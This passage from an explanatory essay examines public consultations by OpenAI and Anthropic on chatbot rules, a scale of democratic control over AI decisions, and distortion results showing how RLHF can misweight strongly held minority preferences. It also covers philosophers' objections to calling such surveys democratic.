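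OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They weren't asked to read the Model Spec, but OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers by following it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

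The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If it means that people and the ranker put pairs of answers in the same order 80% of the time, chance alone would produce 50%. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs that a user was suicidal. But the second method would be hard to use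 with a million participants, because one person couldn't read all their reasons.

OpenAI's staff then decided which suggestions to adopt. They considered risks that participants hadn't seen, such as people using a permissive rule for mass manipulation. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand account, OpenAI adopted a change on political content for a broad audience, but didn't adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI admits that it may have misunderstood what participants wanted, because it didn't show them the final proposals.

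In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still says it is investing in this kind of public feedback. It isn't clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic has held a follow-up to these consultations in 2026.

### How much power participants had

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale of public control over AI decisions in *Democratic AI is Possible*. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, it consults people and interprets their answers as it likes. At level 2, participants write a rule that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the company can't veto a feasible decision. At level 4, it has also promised to hold such a process whenever certain conditions arise, such as the release of a new model. At level 5, participants control the decision-making process itself, including when and how to hold votes.

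Ovadya and colleagues think Anthropic's experiment was arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model that it released. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its criteria in advance for editing and rejecting statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

They don't rate the other two consultations, but we can apply their definitions. OpenAI's was at level 1, because the company interpreted people's answers and decided what to do about them. The moral graph didn't bind or inform any particular decision, so it transferred no power.

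| | Constitution, 2023 | Moral graph, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 American adults | 500 Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What the method used | Votes | Judgements about which values are wiser | Rankings and written reasons |
| Type of preference | Actual | Somewhat reflective | Actual |
| What changed | Research model; one clause in a released model | No model | Some rules in the Model Spec |
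| Final say | Anthropic and its partner | The researchers | OpenAI |
| Democracy level | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three combined people's answers according to how strongly they felt, as quadratic voting tries to do.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants were representative and well informed, whether they had time to deliberate, and whether others could manipulate the result. If a process does badly on these criteria, making it binding could commit a company to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove posts from Facebook and other sites, reaches level 4 for individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public.

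John's proposal would need far more than level 1. If a company can discard the result, its own values still determine the outcome whenever they conflict with everyone else's.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Companies also learn people's preferences less formally, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers at a time and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which gives answers the scores that best explain these choices, and then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. RLHF seems to add up people's preferences, but it assumes that everyone has the same ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that it can do badly when preferences differ.

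They let each person's utility for an answer range from 0 to 1, and assume that someone picks answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. If it is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the better answer. The distortion for a given population is

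$$\frac{\text{highest average utility available}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}},$$

and a method's distortion is the highest value this can take in any population, once there are plenty of comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If it is 2, people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

Suppose 19 people out of 100 value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 81 value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. X has an average utility of 0.19 and Y has 0.081. If $\beta$ is 5, each of the 19 picks X about 99.3% of the time, and each of the 81 picks Y about 62.2% of the time. Y then wins about 50.5% of the comparisons, so training favours Y, even though X would give people about 2.3 times as much utility on average.

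The 19 care ten times as much as the others, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. Nobody can be more than 100% likely to pick an answer, so very strong preferences have less effect on the data than they should.

More data of this kind won't solve the problem. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

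when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5, and about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. If people make several comparisons each, the limit still applies to any method that gives little chance to an answer that loses to every other answer.

| Method | Free to give any answer | Has to stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
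| RLHF | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | At least exponential in $\beta$, and sometimes unlimited |

Nash learning, which achieves the best possible guarantee, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF does much worse in the second column, which matters because developers usually limit how much training can change a model. For example, people might mostly compare answers A1 and A2 with a third answer that nearly everyone prefers, but that the model can hardly ever give. The reward model then scores A1 and A2 mainly by how each does against the third answer. A2 can get the higher score because a tiny minority loves it, even if almost everyone else prefers A1.

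These are guarantees about the worst population, so the method with the better guarantee can still do worse in a particular case, such as the worked choice. Suppose everyone's scores are divided by 10, $\beta$ is 5, and people compare all three options equally often. RLHF, if free to choose any option, then picks A when the nature-lovers score B at 8 and B when they score it at 9.9, just as the utilitarian sum does. The second result is extremely close, with B winning 73.9% of its comparisons and A winning 73.8% when the indifferent people are left out. Nash learning picks A both times because A narrowly beats B head to head.

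RLHF can match the sum here because people choose inconsistently. A nature-lover who only slightly prefers A to B often picks B, so unlike a majority vote, the comparisons contain some information about how strongly people feel.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) continues this line of research with guarantees for groups. The basic result implies that ordinary training may not produce enlightened preference utilitarianism, even when people are well informed. If every comparison reflected an enlightened preference, the data could still be insufficient to identify the answer with the highest total utility.

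### Whether this is democracy

Some political philosophers object that even a perfect method of adding up preferences wouldn't make a system democratic. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh criticise AI researchers for using the word "democratic" too loosely. One project they criticise is "Democratic AI", which used machine learning to design an economic policy that a majority of players in a game preferred.

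They describe three accounts of democracy that such projects neglect. Joseph Schumpeter held that voters choose between competing leaders, who then have to make strategic decisions. Robert Dahl emphasised the many organisations through which people press their interests. Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative democrats want people to exchange arguments, and expect some of them to change their minds. An algorithm that takes everyone's preferences as given does not allow for that.

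Sætra and colleagues also worry about who benefits from the label. If companies with the data, computing power and expertise make more and more political decisions, the result may be closer to an oligarchy, even if they constantly survey the public.

This objection fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations well. Participants couldn't discuss the questions with one another, form a party, or replace the people who interpreted their answers. The moral graph did more to make participants think about other people's values, and 70% said they had learned something about those values. But they spoke to a chatbot and read its stories, and never had to debate an opponent.

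A consultation can be useful without being a complete democratic system. Governments consult the public before passing laws, but don't treat this as a substitute for elections. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic system as several interacting processes that check one another. In such a system, a survey could identify disagreements, an assembly chosen by lot could discuss them, and an independent body could make the AI company explain why it rejected any proposal.

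*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI could help large numbers of people deliberate, without replacing their judgement. Sætra and colleagues might welcome this, since they want developers to explore how AI can promote understanding and deliberation. They would still object to a company that ran only the survey and called its model democratic.

### From chatbots to the far future

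The participants were deciding how a present-day chatbot should talk to people. Much of what they wanted, such as honesty and clear explanations, is useful whatever your ultimate goals are. The nature-lovers and the dissenter in the worked choice could all vote for an honest chatbot and still disagree about what to do with other planets.

On a typical statement in Anthropic's experiment, the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues hope this means that public input could transcend partisan divides. But participants voted on each principle separately, so they could support both free speech and protection from harm without choosing between them. OpenAI's participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another either. People dividing up a limited number of galaxies would have to make such choices, so the high level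 of agreement is less encouraging than it looks.

We also learn little from the consultations about informed preferences for the far future. A parent knows a lot about children who won't do their homework, but nobody has experience of creating digital minds or settling a galaxy. And the participants were all people alive today, so we can't learn from them how to count animals or future generations.

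These consultations provide better evidence about procedures. They show that ordinary people can write principles a developer can use, and that many will accept a result that doesn't favour their own values. This evidence would be stronger if participants stood to lose something they cared about. Researchers could give them real money to divide between causes, let them hear the arguments, and see whether those on the losing side still thought the process fair. Repeating the questions after months of discussion would also show whether people's values move closer together, although even a year is very short compared with the reflection Yudkowsky had in mind.

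Opinions about today's chatbots could still affect the far future by accident, if developers kept rules based on them in much more powerful systems. A rule that makes sense for a chatbot, such as declining to take sides on politics, might be a poor one for an AI that has to decide how to divide a galaxy.
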